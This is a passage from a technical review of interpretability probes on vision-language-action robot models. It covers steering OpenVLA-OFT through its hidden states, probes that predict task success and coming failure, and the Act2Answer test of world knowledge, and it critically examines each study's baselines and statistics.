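The weights also have to reflect the order of the commands. Closing the gripper and then lifting raises the cup, while lifting and then closing leaves it behind, even though the total amount of each command is the same. Jeong and colleagues therefore describe an action by its signature, a list of integrals that includes terms such as

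$$S^{ij}(u) = \int_{0 \le t_1 \le t_2 \le H} u^i(t_1)\,u^j(t_2)\,dt_1\,dt_2,$$

where $u^i$ and $u^j$ are two of the commands and $H$ is the length of the action. Let $u^i$ be closing, at a rate of 1 for one second, and $u^j$ be lifting, at 5 cm per second for one second. If closing comes first, the term is 5. If lifting comes first, it is 0. The probe weights are then $\gamma_\psi(u) = L_\psi S(u)$, where $L_\psi$ is a fixed matrix for each quantity, fitted to data when the method is applied to a trained model.

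### What the theorems establish

Jeong and colleagues prove that for any finite set of quantities and any tolerated error, however small, some representation $\lambda$ and some matrices $L_\psi$ predict all of the quantities to within that error. The proof constructs the representation from the equations of motion, much as a Taylor series approximates a curve from its derivatives. Only an experiment can show whether a trained VLA has learned a representation like this.

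The theorem also requires smooth dynamics, bounded commands and a sufficiently short action. The smoothness assumption is questionable for grasping, because contact forces appear suddenly when the fingers touch the cup.

A second theorem covers steering. It assumes that the policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to a base preference times $\exp\langle\lambda, S(u)\rangle$, and that the probe is exact. Moving the representation a distance $\alpha$ along the probe's direction then multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(\alpha\,\psi(F_u(x)))$. For example, if two equally likely movements would leave the cup at 10 and 12 cm, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per centimetre, the higher outcome becomes $e$ times as likely as the lower one. Its probability rises from 50% to 73%, and the expected height rises from 11 to about 11.5 cm. Under these assumptions, a larger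 $\alpha$ never lowers the expected height. Jeong and colleagues confirmed the mathematics in a simple navigation problem with 671 candidate movements, but they built the ideal representation by hand.

### The test on OpenVLA-OFT

They used OpenVLA-OFT as the trained model, on one LIBERO-Long task in which the robot puts a white mug on one plate and a yellow-and-white mug on another. They saved the simulator's state at regular intervals. From each of 404 saved states, they ran the policy's own eight-step action chunk and 31 smooth variations on it, which gave nearly 13,000 outcomes. The probes read a compressed version of the last layer's hidden states at the action tokens, just before the small network that turns those hidden states into motor values.

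They compared four ways of predicting how far a mug would move. The first uses only the hidden state and ignores the candidate action. The second, the additive probe, uses both but gives an action the same effect in every state, so it would have to predict that the cup in the earlier example rises by the same amount whether or not the gripper holds it. The third, the action-conditioned probe, lets the effect depend on the state. The fourth is an unrestricted neural network. The table gives the $R^2$ for each on held-out episodes.

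| Predicted change | Hidden state only | Additive | Action-conditioned | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, height | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| White mug, sideways ($y$) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, sideways ($x$) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gripper, height | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The action-conditioned probe outperforms the additive probe on every mug coordinate, and the neural network improves on the action-conditioned probe by at most about 0.03. For the gripper, the additive probe does as well as the action-conditioned one. This is expected, because the same command moves the gripper by about the same amount wherever it is.

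Jeong and colleagues emphasise the prediction of a mug's final height. For the white mug, a static probe that assumes the mug will stay where it is scores 0.64, while the action-conditioned probe scores 0.95. But most of that improvement doesn't require the candidate action, since adding the change predicted from the hidden state alone raises the score to 0.92. The candidates were all variations on the policy's own chunk, which the hidden states at this point largely determine, so a probe can roughly predict the arm's motion without the candidate action as input. The clearest support for action-conditioned prediction is the smaller gain in the table, from 0.80 to 0.90 in the best case.

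Jeong and colleagues steered the model by changing only the hidden states that enter the final small network, while keeping the physical scene fixed. They used the probe to find which changes in the action would raise the mug, and the network's derivatives to find which changes in the hidden states would produce such an action. Steering along the resulting direction steadily increased the chosen quantity in 138 of 140 held-out tests, covering seven quantities. The white mug's height differed by 12.9 mm between the strongest push down and the strongest push up, the same as with a direction computed from the simulator. The difference was 2.1 mm with the probe's direction but without the final network's derivatives, and -2.2 mm with the static probe's direction, which moved the mug the wrong way.

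The effects of steering build up as the robot keeps acting. After 2.4 seconds of a held-out episode, the gripper was 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm away with steering towards the mug and 20 cm away with steering against it. Steering towards the other mug shifted the arm's path by a few centimetres, but the robot still went for the white one.

This is a precise way to control the arm, but it does not show that OpenVLA-OFT chooses its actions by predicting where the mug will go. The intervention comes after the whole language model has run, and a suitable change to the final network's input will produce almost any small change in the movement. Information about which movement raises the mug could come entirely from the probe, which learned it from thousands of simulated outcomes.

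### Telling prediction from description

The same doubt applies to the decoding scores. In the cup example, the hidden state contained only the cup's current height and whether the gripper held it, not a prediction. The probe still predicted the effect of lifting perfectly, because the physics was in the probe's own weights.

One way to test whether the VLA predicts the effects of actions or only perceives the scene well is to give the same action-conditioned probe a plain description of the scene, such as the simulator's object positions and grasp states, and then the features of an image encoder. Jeong and colleagues' comparisons vary the form of the probe but keep OpenVLA-OFT's hidden states as its input. If a plain description scored as well, good perception would be enough to explain the result. If the VLA's hidden states did clearly better, especially for unfamiliar objects or when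 the probe had far fewer simulated outcomes to learn from, it would be more plausible that the model itself predicts some of the effects.

A stricter test would use a probe trained only to read the cup's present height, not to predict the outcomes of actions. A researcher could feed a candidate action into the model and apply the probe to the hidden states that come after it. The original OpenVLA makes this possible in principle, because it takes its earlier action tokens as input when it generates the later ones. Suppose the height reading rose after an upward command when the gripper held the cup, but stayed the same when the cup stood on a shelf. The model would have to be computing the command's effect, because the camera image would not have changed and the probe would not have been trained to predict the effect of lifting. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the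 model might represent a future height along a different direction from a present one.

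## Reading progress, success and coming failure

Imitation training does not reward a VLA for estimating whether an attempt is going well. If its layers carried such an estimate anyway, a probe could warn an operator before the robot failed, without a second model to monitor it. Several groups have found that hidden states predict success and failure well. It is harder to show that these predictions contain more information than the camera image, elapsed time or task name would give.

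### A score for how close the robot is to success

In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang and colleagues used 1,400 successful and failed attempts at LIBERO-Goal tasks, with 311,719 frames in total. They gave frame $t$ of a successful $T$-step attempt the score

$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t}$$

and gave every frame of a failed attempt 0. The last frame of a success therefore scores 1, a frame 50 steps earlier scores 0.61, and one 100 steps earlier 0.37. A failed attempt scores 0 even in the frames before anything went wrong.

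The score resembles a value function, which in reinforcement learning gives the average reward a policy earns from a given state onward. Zhang and colleagues call their score only "value-like", partly because it reflects how one attempt ended rather than the average outcome from that state.

Ridge probes were trained to predict the score from frozen features. The table gives the $R^2$ for each model's best layer. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

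| Input to the probe | New attempts at familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The robot's own joint and gripper readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Elapsed share of the attempt | 0.03 | 0.03 |

π0.5's best features, in both columns, came from its vision encoder. The encoder processes the image before the model combines it with the instruction, so its output is the same whatever the robot has to do. It does the same job as DINOv2 and beats it by only 0.04 or 0.05. On new tasks, OpenVLA's best features also came from its vision encoders. On familiar tasks they came from layer 7 of its language model, which beat DINOv2 by 0.07. That small margin is about all these baselines leave to the VLA itself, and it compares the best of many VLA layers with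 a single set of DINOv2 features.

A picture can predict success at a task it doesn't name because it can show which task the robot is doing. If the wine bottle is halfway to the rack, the instruction was almost certainly to put it there. Even the random projection reached three-quarters of π0.5's $R^2$ on familiar tasks.

π0's low score is puzzling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model specialised for generating actions loses information about outcomes. But π0's best features on new tasks also came from its vision encoder, and they did much worse than a random projection, so a fault in extracting the features is another possible explanation.

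The elapsed-time baseline is weaker than it looks because Zhang and colleagues measured time as a share of each attempt's final length, which doesn't show whether an attempt is running long. A plain count of steps would probably have done better, because most successful attempts finished within 150 steps and the limit was 300.

The probes transferred badly on other benchmarks. For OpenVLA on Calvin, $R^2$ fell from 0.30 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new ones. For π0.5 on RobotWin, it fell below zero.

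### Comparing attempts at the same step

To remove the influence of the clock, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and the same time step. They kept pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.20 and counted how often the probe ranked the higher-scoring frame first:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{right}} + \tfrac{1}{2} N_{\text{tied}}}{N_{\text{pairs}}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{right}}$ is the number of pairs the probe ranks correctly, $N_{\text{tied}}$ the number in which it gives both frames the same value, and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the total. Suppose two attempts at pushing a plate have reached step 80. The first succeeds after 100 steps, so its frame scores 0.83, while the second fails, so its frame scores 0. The probe ranks the pair correctly if it gives the first frame the higher value.

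The main π0.5 probe correctly ranked 94.2% of 4,605 pairs from three tasks. Ten versions of the probe with different layers and random seeds averaged 92.2%. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels within pairs, accuracy fell to 50%. But any probe would score about 50% after such a swap, so this control tests the scoring method but gives little evidence about the probe.

The pair test prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising the task or estimating the time, because both frames come from the same task and time step. The probe can still use anything visible in the image. At step 80, for example, the plate may already be moving in one attempt while the gripper has closed without gripping anything in the other. Some pairs may also contain two successes, one further along than the other.

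An image encoder might also rank many of these pairs correctly. Zhang and colleagues report the test only for two layers of π0.5's backbone, not for DINOv2, CLIP or π0.5's own vision encoder. They also do not state whether the probe was trained on the attempts in the pairs. The 94% is good evidence that the probe reads more than elapsed time or the task label, but it does not show that a VLA outperforms an ordinary vision network.

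Another of their tests keeps the image and changes the instruction. If the bottle is almost on the rack, an estimate of success should be high for "put the wine bottle on the rack" and low for "turn on the stove". Predictions from π0.5's vision encoder did not change, as expected. Predictions from the final layer of the backbone were higher for the correct instruction in 54% of cases. This figure was 45% with a different random seed and 37% at a middle layer.

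The direction of the shift also depended on the task. On average, the correct instruction raised the prediction by 1.24 for the wine rack but lowered it by 1.40 for the top drawer. Both shifts are larger than the score's entire 0-to-1 range. The instruction clearly affects the probe's prediction, but not in the way it should affect an estimate of success.

### Choosing actions with the probe's help

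Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to choose among π0.5's actions. At each decision, they sampled 16 candidate movements and kept the first five actions of each. They saved the simulator's state, tried each candidate from that state, and recorded whether it completed the task, how much reward it received, and what the probe predicted from the resulting image.

If any candidates completed the task, the selector took the one with the highest probe score from that group. Otherwise, it put reward and probe score on a common scale and took the candidate with the highest sum. The simulator then returned to the saved state, and the robot carried out the chosen actions.

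| Task | Attempts per method | π0.5's default action | Random choice among samples | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the bottle on the wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, guided choice raised success by almost 18 percentage points over the default. Random choice accounts for 7 of those points, so part of the gain came from sampling alone. The other 11 came from using simulated futures to guide the choice. An attempt of 300 steps allows 60 decisions, so the selector could check up to 960 short simulations and choose any that finished the task.

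Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a selector that uses the same simulated successes and rewards but no probe score, so the gain can't be credited to the probe alone. The probe's share depends partly on the reward. If the simulator gives no reward until the task is complete, the probe score determined most of the choices, but if the reward rises as the plate approaches its goal, most of the gain may have come from the simulator.

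The method is also slow, taking 482 seconds per plate attempt compared with 22 for the default. In a small follow-up, the researchers trained a scorer that needs less computation to imitate the selector without trying out each candidate. It succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts at opening the top drawer, compared with 35 for random choice, but in only 23 of 50 at the middle drawer, compared with 25 for random choice.

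### Progress as an alarm

A monitor for a real robot has to work without a simulator. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built one from a probe that predicts the fraction of a demonstration still remaining. It compares this prediction with the fraction that should remain by now:

$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right),$$

where $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the probe's prediction and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful attempt. If successes take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe reads 0.8, the scene looks like step 40, and the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

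The team trained the probe on 300 successful demonstrations of six VLABench tasks and tested it on 600 rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures. People marked when each failure began. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, first for whole rollouts and then for single steps, where 0.5 is chance. The novelty detectors flag inputs unlike those in successful attempts.

| Monitor | Needs failed attempts for training | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
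|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe on π0.5 | No | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| *SAFE*'s small network on π0.5 | Yes | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| Novelty detector on π0.5 | No | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Novelty detector on DINO image features | No | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| Uncertainty of the predicted actions | No | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.80 |

The progress probe's best result is its stability on new tasks. The novelty detectors get much worse on these tasks, perhaps because everything about a new task looks unusual. On familiar tasks, however, the detector that used only image features was better than the probe at identifying the steps where something had gone wrong.

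The score depends partly on elapsed time. Even a probe that always output 0.5 would produce a score that rises throughout the rollout. If failed rollouts run until the time limit while successful ones stop early, this probe would rank most failures above most successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report a monitor that uses elapsed time alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.91 comes from elapsed time.

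One of their comparisons gives a partial answer by keeping the clock and changing the model that the probe reads. The AUROC was 0.93 with π0.5 and 0.88 with PaliGemma, the VLM from which π0.5 was built. With Robometer, a VLM trained to judge progress in robot videos, it was 0.61, or 0.81 after fine-tuning on these tasks. The clock evidently isn't enough to produce a high score, but a VLM with no robot training scores nearly as high as π0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute π0.5's lead to learning from actions, but π0.5 had also trained on these scenes and PaliGemma had not.

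The probe's alarms often come late. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts, it had caught 19% of failures halfway through the episode, 54% three-quarters of the way through and 64% by the end. The probe's main practical advantage over Robometer is speed. It adds 0.026 milliseconds to each step, while Robometer needs about half a second.

The team tested 120 rollouts of six tasks on a real Franka arm and reports a step-level AUROC of 0.78 for the probe, compared with 0.75 for the fine-tuned Robometer. However, the simple mean of the six task scores is 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for the novelty detector on π0.5's hidden states, so the ranking depends on the averaging method. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored only 0.26, far worse than chance, but it scored 0.84 when trained only on other tasks. The per-task scores are probably very noisy, since each task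 had only about ten failures.

In their earlier study, Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same score to detect camera images altered by noise, blur, a colour shift or a blocked view. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 for whole rollouts, while *SAFE*'s small network reached 0.89 on kinds of alteration it wasn't trained on. But the task was to separate rollouts with altered images from normal ones. A monitor can do that well by detecting abnormal images, even if it can't predict whether the robot is about to fail.

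### Approaching failure or an altered image

Mahato and Ren partly separated these possibilities. When they covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, success fell from 57 to 17 of 100 episodes. A probe could score well on this data just by detecting the rectangle, so they ranked steps only within failed episodes where the rectangle was present in every frame. They tested whether the probe could pick out the 15 steps before the failure.

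The probe's AUROC of 0.972 in this test can't come from the rectangle alone. It could still come from elapsed time, because the steps before a failure tend to be late in the episode, especially when the failure is a timeout. Starting states shared between the probe's training and test runs may also have helped. Simple rules set the time of each failure, and nobody checked the results by hand. One rule is that the gripper gets less than 1.5 cm closer to its target in 25 steps, if the simulator's units are metres.

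Mahato and Ren also tried a much cruder monitor, which measures how far a hidden state lies along the line from the average successful episode to the average failed one. On shifted images, where the trained probe's AUROC dropped to 0.689, the crude monitor's fell only from 0.654 to 0.635. Most of the trained probe's lead was therefore specific to the covered images or to those particular runs. A colour change could not serve as another test of the probe because it caused no failures.

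As a baseline, Mahato and Ren measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied under small random changes to the image, which scored 0.496, no better than chance. But this baseline measures only how unstable the commands are and ignores their values. The probe read the hidden state from OpenVLA's last action token, when six of the seven commands were already part of the input, so it may partly have detected a characteristic movement, such as an arm that has stalled. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that they have not shown that the hidden states add anything beyond the pixels or other information about the actions.

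The same probe also averaged 3.3 warnings per episode on unaltered images. Some may have been right, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 unaltered episodes in the researchers' main test. An operator would still find several interruptions per attempt hard to tolerate, especially as the researchers set the threshold using these same episodes.

### Learning from failed attempts

Most of these monitors learn what success looks like, but *SAFE* also learns from failures. *SAFE* plots π0-FAST's hidden states in two dimensions and shows that those from failed attempts at different tasks drifted into the same region, called the "failure zone". In one example, the hidden states moved into the zone when the robot dropped a pot.

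*SAFE* has two versions. In one, a small network gives every step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. The other uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a running summary of earlier steps. Both use a threshold that changes during the attempt. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from the scores of successful attempts, so that a new success should stay below it throughout with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds only if the new attempts resemble the earlier ones.

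Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the small network averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks. A much simpler method, which measures the distance from a hidden state to its nearest neighbours in earlier data, averaged 0.74. Methods based on the probabilities of OpenVLA's and π0-FAST's action tokens did worse, at 0.54 to 0.62. On new tasks with π0-FAST, however, the small network scored 0.80, while the nearest-neighbour method and a comparison of ten sampled actions both scored 0.85. Because all of these methods used the VLA's hidden states or outputs, *SAFE*'s comparison doesn't show whether image features would have been enough.

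*SAFE* also treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including a good approach before the robot drops the pot. Park, Li and colleagues argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this hides the moments that indicate failure, and their detector tries to locate those moments.

In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, Yang and Mokalla studied π0.5's action expert, which the progress probes leave out. They trained probes to predict movement direction and gripper state, then used the probes' confidence to predict failure on LIBERO. They also summarised which parts of the image the expert attended to. Confidence about direction predicted failure best. Attention was also useful, while confidence about the gripper was weaker.

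Yang and Mokalla used probes trained on random labels as one baseline and report that meaningful direction labels mattered. This suggests that the expert's hidden states look different when its movement is about to go wrong or already has. Their signals summarize whole episodes, so the results do not establish how early a warning could come.

### Warning before the point of no return

An alarm that comes before the end of an episode may still be too late if, for example, a mug has already rolled off the table. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) compared the timing of warnings with a point of no return. They saved states from failed OpenVLA rollouts on LIBERO-Long, restarted the simulator from each one, and let the policy continue four times with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the first tested state such that no continuation succeeds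 from it or from any later tested state.

Their predictor reads the hidden states of the image tokens at layer 0, averaged over the last 40 steps. They trained a separate classifier for each time step. Successful rollouts end sooner, so the later classifiers learned mostly from failures, and the predicted probability of failure can rise with time alone. They also tested a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a combination of at most 64 of 2,048 features. To keep elapsed time from affecting the scores, they compared failures and successes at matching time steps. Before the point of no return, the predictor separated the two with an AUROC of 0.65 from the raw hidden states and 0.71 from the sparse features, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

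These scores may reflect little more than which task the robot was attempting. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy, and the image often reveals the task. Ranking all 500 rollouts by their task's success rate alone gives an AUROC of about 0.70. Rogers and colleagues compared their classifier with always guessing the more common outcome, which doesn't test whether the classifier is just recognizing the task.

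The next table shows how their predictor performs as an alarm. A timely warning is one that comes before the point of no return.

| Predicted failure probability that triggers the alarm | Successful rollouts with a false alarm | Failures with a timely warning | Median steps from a timely warning to the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

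These false-alarm rates would be a bigger problem for a policy that succeeds more often. If a robot succeeded in 950 of 1,000 attempts and the rates in the middle row still held, the alarm would give a timely warning in about 28 of the 50 failures but would also interrupt about 238 successful attempts.

Individual sparse features can help people see what went wrong, even when they work poorly as failure alarms. Of the 30 rollouts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, across four tasks. In the examples the researchers examined, the arm had usually stalled near the object. They describe such features as markers of an outcome, not causes of it.

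### An alarm and a representation of failure

An operator who wants to stop a robot in time can use any signal that comes early enough and is usually right, whether it comes from the clock, the camera or the task's past record. Hidden states are convenient because the policy computes them anyway. Showing that a VLA represents its own failure requires more evidence than a useful warning signal.

Whether a robot has failed depends on its instruction. The same image of a bottle on a rack shows success at one task and failure at another, so a probe's output should change in the right direction when only the instruction changes. The output of Zhang and colleagues' probe changed in inconsistent directions, and that of Bhardwaj and colleagues' original progress probe hardly changed at all. Rogers and colleagues' predictor would fail this test because it uses only OpenVLA's image tokens, which can't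 depend on the instruction.

Whether a policy fails depends on what it is about to do as well as on the scene. Any good vision network could learn that a dropped mug makes failure likely, but two policies facing the same intact scene can have very different chances of success because one tends to miss the mug's handle. To test whether a policy represents its own chances, a researcher could restart both policies many times from the same saved states and measure how often each succeeds. If the first policy represents its own chances, a probe on its hidden states should predict its success rate better than a probe on the second policy's hidden states or on an image encoder.

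Such a test would need another control, since the hidden states may reveal only the next movement. The researcher could also give every probe the first policy's planned action and check whether that policy's hidden states still had an advantage. The test would also need far more than four restarts per state. If one of four continuations succeeds, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 70%.

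## World knowledge: answers given by moving an object and answers read from the layers

Robot demonstrations rarely show celebrities, road signs or clock faces. A VLA that recognises them has probably kept that knowledge from the web images and text its VLM was trained on. Kachaev and colleagues built a test called Act2Answer to measure how much of this knowledge a robot can still act on. They took the idea from cognitive science, where researchers test subjects that can't speak by watching what they choose. The same study also trained probes to read the correct answers from the models' layers.

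### One question as an episode

In each simulated episode, the robot answers a question by putting a cube on one of two pictures on a table. For the instruction "Put the cube on the more smiling person", the pictures show two people. The movement is much the same for every question, so a robot that can answer the easy questions has the motor skill for the hard ones.

The 1,720 questions fall into 12 categories and come from five existing benchmarks for VLMs. Kachaev and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the questions as short instructions, then checked and edited the results by hand. They also removed pictures whose details would be too small for a robot's low-resolution camera. The robot gets each question twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, which makes 3,440 episodes.

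An answer counts as correct if the cube ends up within a set distance of the centre of the correct picture. A cube within that distance of the other picture's centre is a wrong answer, and a cube anywhere else is a miss. The score is the share of correct answers, so wrong answers and misses lower it equally.

A robot that guesses and never misses scores 50% on average. To decide whether a score differs from guessing, Kachaev and colleagues use a band around 50% with a half-width of

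$$\Delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes. Most categories have 300 episodes, so the band runs from 44.3% to 55.7%. For celebrities, with 140 episodes, it runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The two versions of a question are not fully independent, and counting each question once widens the usual half-width from 5.7 to about 8 points.

Swapping the pictures stops a robot from scoring well by always choosing the same side. Suppose a policy ignores the question, goes left with probability $l$, goes right with probability $r$ and misses with probability $m$. Its average score over the two layouts is

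$$\frac{l+r}{2} = \frac{1-m}{2},$$

which is 50% if it never misses, whichever side it prefers. SpatialVLA, a model trained almost entirely on robot data, scored 90% on symmetry questions in one layout and 0% in the other. Its average of 45% is what a policy would get by always heading for the same side and missing a tenth of the time.

### What the robots answered

The table shows the scores for six released models in selected categories. The last column is the plain average over all 12 categories. The first three models trained mainly on robot data, and the last three also trained on vision-language data.

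| Model | Colour | Shape | Emotion | Counting | Clock time | Celebrities | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 89% | 64% | 48% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 53% |
| π0 | 86% | 49% | 51% | 50% | 48% | 38% | 50% |
| SpatialVLA | 87% | 83% | 47% | 52% | 46% | 55% | 56% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 90% | 66% | 53% | 48% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | 91% | 82% | 63% | 48% | 52% | 68% | 62% |
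| Magma | 89% | 81% | 72% | 51% | 77% | 94% | 72% |

Every model could act on colour. OpenVLA also did better than chance on shape, but its other ten scores were all within the chance band. Magma scored above the band in ten categories, including 94% on celebrities and 88% on public-information signs.

Scores near the edge of the band deserve less attention, because about two of the 72 scores would have landed above it if all six models had guessed in all 12 categories. Kachaev and colleagues list SpatialVLA's 55% on celebrities as a gain, although it lies inside their own band for that category. They also write that no VLA beat chance on symmetry, but Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 scored 58%, just above the band.

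The physical set-up also affects the scores. When the researchers made the pictures 40% larger, OpenVLA's score on colour fell from 89% to 71% and π0's from 86% to 67%, while Magma's rose slightly. The larger pictures did not change OpenVLA's or π0's knowledge of colour, so Act2Answer partly measures how well a policy copes with an unfamiliar set-up.

### Why a score at chance does not locate the fault

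OpenVLA's 50% on celebrities is ambiguous. The model may no longer recognise the faces or connect them to names, or it may have identified the right person and still moved the cube to its usual side. InternVLA-M1 scored 87% on traffic signs in one layout and 20% in the other, which shows a strong preference for one side. That preference may have overridden an answer, or the model may have defaulted to that side because it had no answer.

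The colour results narrow the possible explanations somewhat, since OpenVLA could evidently place the cube and connect an instruction to a picture. But recognising a face takes finer visual detail than seeing a patch of colour, so poor vision could still explain the difference.

Misses make the scores harder to interpret. If a policy missed in 40% of episodes and chose correctly in five-sixths of the rest, it would score 50%, which would understate its knowledge. The results tables do not separate wrong answers from misses. *From Intention to Execution* found that in unfamiliar scenes, policies often showed coherent intentions but carried them out badly, so the scores could realistically be too low for this reason.

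Misses may also explain an apparent case of forgetting. After Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on demonstrations from a small pick-and-place dataset, its score fell from 49% to 37% on clock time and from 50% to 42% on celebrities. The model had shown no usable knowledge in those categories before fine-tuning. A policy that ignored the question would score 37% if it missed in 26% of episodes, so fine-tuning may only have made the model worse at reaching the pictures. A version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning stayed within three points of the original in every category.

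### Comparing the robots with their VLMs

To estimate how much knowledge was lost in robot training, Kachaev and colleagues showed VLMs the first camera image of an episode and asked in text whether the named object was on the left or the right. Prismatic, the VLM that OpenVLA was built on, scored 99% on celebrities, 96% on clock time and 82% on emotion. OpenVLA, which answered by moving an object, scored about 50% on each. The researchers report that the original VLMs scored 20 to 40 points higher than the VLAs built on them in most categories.

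This comparison does not work for π0. PaliGemma, its VLM, scored between 47% and 53% in every category, including 47% on colour, where π0 scored 86%. PaliGemma can probably tell colours apart, since it correctly answered more than half the questions when Aissi and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of ordinary photographs. It probably could not handle this form of multiple-choice prompt, so its scores do not measure what π0 lost. The comparison also fails for OpenVLA on counting. Prismatic scored only 52% on counting in text, so OpenVLA's 48% is not evidence of forgetting.

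The wording of the question also affects scores. One VLM, Qwen3-8B, fell from 86% to 55% on emotion and from 81% to 50% on symmetry when "Put cube on" replaced "Do you see". Kachaev and colleagues describe the effect of this wording as slight, and for many categories it was. On celebrities, three of the four VLMs they tested still scored 100%, and the fourth scored 73%. OpenVLA's deficit on celebrities is therefore probably real, but its deficit on emotion could be partly due to the wording of the instruction.

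### Reading the correct answer from the layers

Kachaev and colleagues used probes to test whether the missing knowledge had been erased. They trained a separate linear classifier on every layer, using the hidden states of all tokens. The classifier had to predict which side had the correct picture in each episode, regardless of where the robot put the cube. For action experts that refine their output in steps, they did this for every step. They probed emotion, attribute, state and counting, four categories in which most of the robots had scored near chance.

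Accuracy was often highest in the middle layers of the backbone and fell towards the layers that produce the action. To summarise the fall, the researchers define a retention ratio:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\max_n (s_n^{\text{action}} - c)}{\max_n (s_n^{\text{backbone}} - c)}.$$

Here $s_n$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $n$, and $c$ is chance accuracy (50%). For π0, the best accuracy was 64.99% in the backbone and 55.40% in the action expert, so the ratio is $5.40/14.99 = 0.36$. About a third of the above-chance signal in the backbone was still readable in the expert.

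The formula printed in the paper has the action term in both the numerator and the denominator, which would make every ratio almost exactly 1. The published ratios fit only with the backbone in the denominator, which is how Kachaev and colleagues describe the measure on the project's web page. Small differences remain, such as for OpenVLA, where the averages give 0.78 but the published ratio is 0.77. Kachaev and colleagues could have produced these differences by calculating a ratio for each category before averaging.

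The last column of the next table shows each robot's average acting score over the four probed categories. SmolVLA has no acting scores in the main results.

| Model | Best backbone probe | Best action-part probe | Published retention | Robot's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.2% | 72.6% | 0.87 | 61% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | 68.0% | 65.0% | 0.82 | 53% |
| SpatialVLA | 65.7% | 62.6% | 0.78 | 49% |
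| OpenVLA | 68.7% | 64.6% | 0.77 | 49% |
| SmolVLA | 63.2% | 57.7% | 0.58 | – |
| π0 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 0.36 | 50% |

### Whether the knowledge is retained but blocked

Kachaev and colleagues suggest that a model may hold the answer in its middle layers but fail to turn it into the right action, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

If the failures came from signal lost on the way to the action, models that lost less should answer better. OpenVLA's ratio is more than twice π0's, yet both robots answered these questions at chance. A probe on OpenVLA's action part was right 64.6% of the time, so any blockage in OpenVLA would have to occur after most of the signal had reached that part. The ratio may not measure the same thing in both models, since only π0 has a separate action expert.

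The probes also had an advantage over the robots because they were trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, whereas the released policies never practised this task. If most of the emotion questions ask for the happier face, a probe could learn that the smiling picture is usually correct and choose it without using the instruction. The hidden states would still have to show which face is smiling, but the probe would supply the rule that the smiling face is the answer. A probe that reads OpenVLA's image patches has no access to the instruction at all.

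Part of the probes' accuracy seems to come from their own training. On the four probed categories, Prismatic's text answers were right 63.5% of the time on average, while the probe on OpenVLA's backbone was right 68.7% of the time. Robot training is unlikely to have improved OpenVLA's knowledge of emotions and counting. A trained probe can extract more from the hidden states than questioning the model does, so the probe's accuracy should not be compared directly with the robot's score.

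Kachaev and colleagues report no baselines for the probes in the main paper or its appendices: no probes of an image encoder or the original VLM, and none trained on random labels. These baselines could have separated information already in the model's layers from what the probe learned in training. The paper also gives no error bars and does not state how the episodes were divided between training and testing.

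The division matters because the best of many layers will score above chance by luck. If 60 of a category's 300 episodes were held out, a probe that guessed at random would have a standard error of 6.5 points in its accuracy. The best of five independent probes like this would average about 57.5%. π0's 55.4% in the action expert could then be luck, while OpenVLA's 64.6% would be harder to explain that way.

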